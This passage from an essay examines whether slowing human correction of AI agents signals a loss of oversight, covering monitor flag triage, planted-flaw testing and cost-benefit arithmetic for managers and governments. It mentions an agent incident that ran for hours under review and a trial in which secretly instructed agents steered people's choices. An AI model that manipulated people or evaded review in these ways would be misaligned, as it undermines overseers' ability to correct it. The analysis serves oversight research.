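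Speed also causes trouble within a single task. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that if an AI acts much faster than the person controlling it, that person may have to act on predictions, and predictions of a complex AI may be poor. In OpenAI's incident, the agent's run continued for 2.5 hours after a person began reviewing it.

### A decline with no threshold

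Some accounts of how people might lose control of AI describe a gradual loss. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that overseers who hand over their work lose their skill task by task. Unlike Park and colleagues, it names no threshold. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time when an automated system misled them or missed a problem, although they had the information to catch the system's mistake.

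Pistillo and colleagues describe a commercial pressure that grows as handoff proceeds. Suppose a research project has ten stages of 10 days each, and an automated stage takes almost no time. Automating the first stage shortens the project from 100 days to 90. Automating the ninth shortens it from 20 days to 10, which doubles the speed. The stages people still do, such as review and approval, therefore become the most tempting to hand over. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* warns that organisations may also relax their safeguards after a period without accidents, even if they were only lucky.

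In that case, correction times could lengthen for years without any tipping point. Suppose the average time doubles every six months, from 3 days to 6 and then 12. If an analyst treats its inverse as the recovery rate, the rate halves every six months and never reaches zero. But a straight line through the last two values will always reach zero six months later, so the analyst will keep predicting a collapse in six months. If the analyst assumes a fold and extends the square of the rate instead, the predicted collapse will always be two months away. Either forecast would keep failing, but each new one would look as convincing as the last.

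Slower correction can do harm even if there is no tipping point. Suppose a company has 5 days to reverse a wrong payment. If people take 3 days on average to find such errors, and the chance of finding one is the same each day, they will find 81 per cent in time. If they take 5.8 days on average, they will find 58 per cent in time. The deadline is a better standard for judging correction times because the company knows it, whereas nobody knows where a tipping point lies.

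Some actions have no such deadline because nobody can undo them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, give deleting a database and emailing an outsider as examples, and say that such tasks need stricter safeguards. Someone has to check these actions before the AI takes them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that every complex system loses control of some of its parts at times. People can recover from a loss that AI causes, but only if they have ways to absorb the failure, reset and rebuild at every level that matters. On this view, recovery is worth measuring whether or not there is a threshold for collapse, but the speed at which reviewers fix errors measures recovery at only one level.

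### Quick corrections that hide unread work

Correction times can also improve while oversight gets worse. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, or 1 in 2,000. If the incident with 5,000 flags happened there and the filter passed on the usual share, people would have only two or three more transcripts to read, and review would take hardly any longer. The backlog of nearly two years arises only if people have to look at every flag. A filter that rated the flags as serious would pass on more, but nobody outside the company can tell from the review time whether it did.

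Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review at most about one transcript in a million. They also worry that overloaded reviewers will approve work without forming their own view. In a trial they cite, people whose AI agent had been secretly told to favour one option chose that option 86 per cent of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

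Companies should report missed errors together with correction times. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws across all agent activity and counting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They would also plant flawed proposals among the decisions that companies reserve for people, and count how many the people reject. If AI agents resolve some flags alone, companies should report those separately. These measures largely answer the objection, but correction times alone are weak evidence about oversight.

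### No past collapses to learn from

Nobody has a set of past collapses of AI oversight, so we can't calculate how often collapses happen, how often correction slows before one, or how often it slows without one. Pistillo and colleagues describe the incidents of 2026 as the first real cases of "bounded" loss of control, in which an AI could do great damage but people can still contain it. The incidents involved all the leading AI companies, but none seems to have published its correction times for the months before them.

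Organisations could create small failures to learn from. Woods describes operators of critical online services who accept small failures, even at important times, because these show which skills and tools help people recover. The operators then study each failure without blaming anyone. A company could similarly give trial review teams more and more work until they fail, and check whether their corrections slowed first.

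The company would need to test many teams to measure the signal's sensitivity precisely. If 10 teams failed and 7 had slowed beforehand, the 95 per cent range for the true sensitivity would run from about 35 to 93 per cent. The company would also need teams that coped, to measure false alarms. Such experiments could show how well the signal works for a review team over days or weeks, but not for a whole company over years, or for a society, so the objection holds where the stakes are highest.

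### People who know that someone is timing them

Reviewers who know managers are timing them may close cases too early, just as traders may sell when they learn of a warning. They may also read more carefully when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues therefore expect planted flaws to overstate how much people catch in ordinary work. If the overstatement were constant, the trend would still be accurate, but reviewers may relax as they get used to the tests, which would look like a slowdown.

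Managers can distort the measurement by changing who makes the corrections. If reviews take too long, a company may let AI agents shut down suspicious runs without asking anyone. Correction times would then fall because people had handed over more control. This might be an improvement, since an agent could stop a run in seconds instead of hours, but the shorter time wouldn't show whether people could still step in if the agents failed.

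Du Plessis and colleagues add that intervening in a system can disrupt the warning signal itself. They also cite evidence that people cooperate less when they are unsure where a threshold lies. Slower correction may therefore fail to persuade rival companies to slow down together, because none of them can tell from it how close they are to danger.

An organisation can limit these effects by not tying anyone's pay to the results or showing them to the review team's managers. It can't remove the effects entirely, so a sudden change in correction times should prompt someone to ask what else has changed.

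### What to do when correction slows

A manager can act sensibly on slower correction without knowing when, or even whether, control will collapse. Suppose a failure of review would cost a company $10 million, and p is the chance that it will happen if nobody acts. Adding reviewers for three months costs $100,000 and halves that chance. Slowing the delegation of work to AI costs $500,000 in lost output and cuts the chance by 80 per cent. The expected gains, in millions of dollars, are

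adding reviewers: 0.5 × 10p − 0.1

slowing delegation: 0.8 × 10p − 0.5.

Adding reviewers is worthwhile if p is above 2 per cent, but slowing delegation is better if p is above about 13 per cent. A rough guess that p lies between these figures is enough to justify adding reviewers.

Testing the team first is better still. Suppose slower correction leads the manager to put p at 5 per cent. For $20,000, someone can plant new errors of many kinds across all the work during a deliberately busy week and follow them for longer than usual. A team heading for failure does badly on this test 80 per cent of the time, and any other team does badly 10 per cent of the time. A bad result raises p to about 30 per cent, and a good one lowers it to about 1 per cent.

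| What the manager knows | p | Gain from adding reviewers | Gain from slowing delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction has slowed, and the team did well on the test | 1% | −$50,000 | −$420,000 |
| Correction has slowed, with no test yet | 5% | $150,000 | −$100,000 |
| Correction has slowed, and the team did badly on the test | 30% | $1.4 million | $1.9 million |

If she adds reviewers at once, her expected gain is $150,000. If she tests first and slows delegation only after a bad result, it is about $230,000 after the cost of the test. At these prices the test would pay for itself even if p were only 1 per cent. She should therefore run such tests regularly, and run one early if correction slows.

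The figures are invented. The right response also depends on what is slowing the team down. More reviewers won't help if work is bypassing them, and new reviewers take time to train. Pistillo and colleagues point out that review teams can't grow quickly during an incident. Slowing delegation can take effect the same day, and in the toy team, cutting arrivals from 48 to 40 a day more than halves the recovery time. If reviewers are losing their skills, they need regular practice without AI, which the World Economic Forum piece compares to pilots flying without autopilot.

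Testing a team under a heavy load also shows how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors, a question Tomašev and colleagues consider crucial. The number varies with the task, so each team has to find its own. A manager who knows it can compare it with the number of agents due to arrive with the next release, and add reviewers or delay some of the work before the team's corrections slow.

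Governments face the same calculation with more money at stake. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that longer review times might justify emergency or shutdown orders. But reviews may also take longer because a company has made its monitors more sensitive, which would produce more flags even if the danger hadn't increased. An inspection could determine the cause and would cost far less than a shutdown, so it should normally come first, unless agents are already doing damage that must be stopped immediately.
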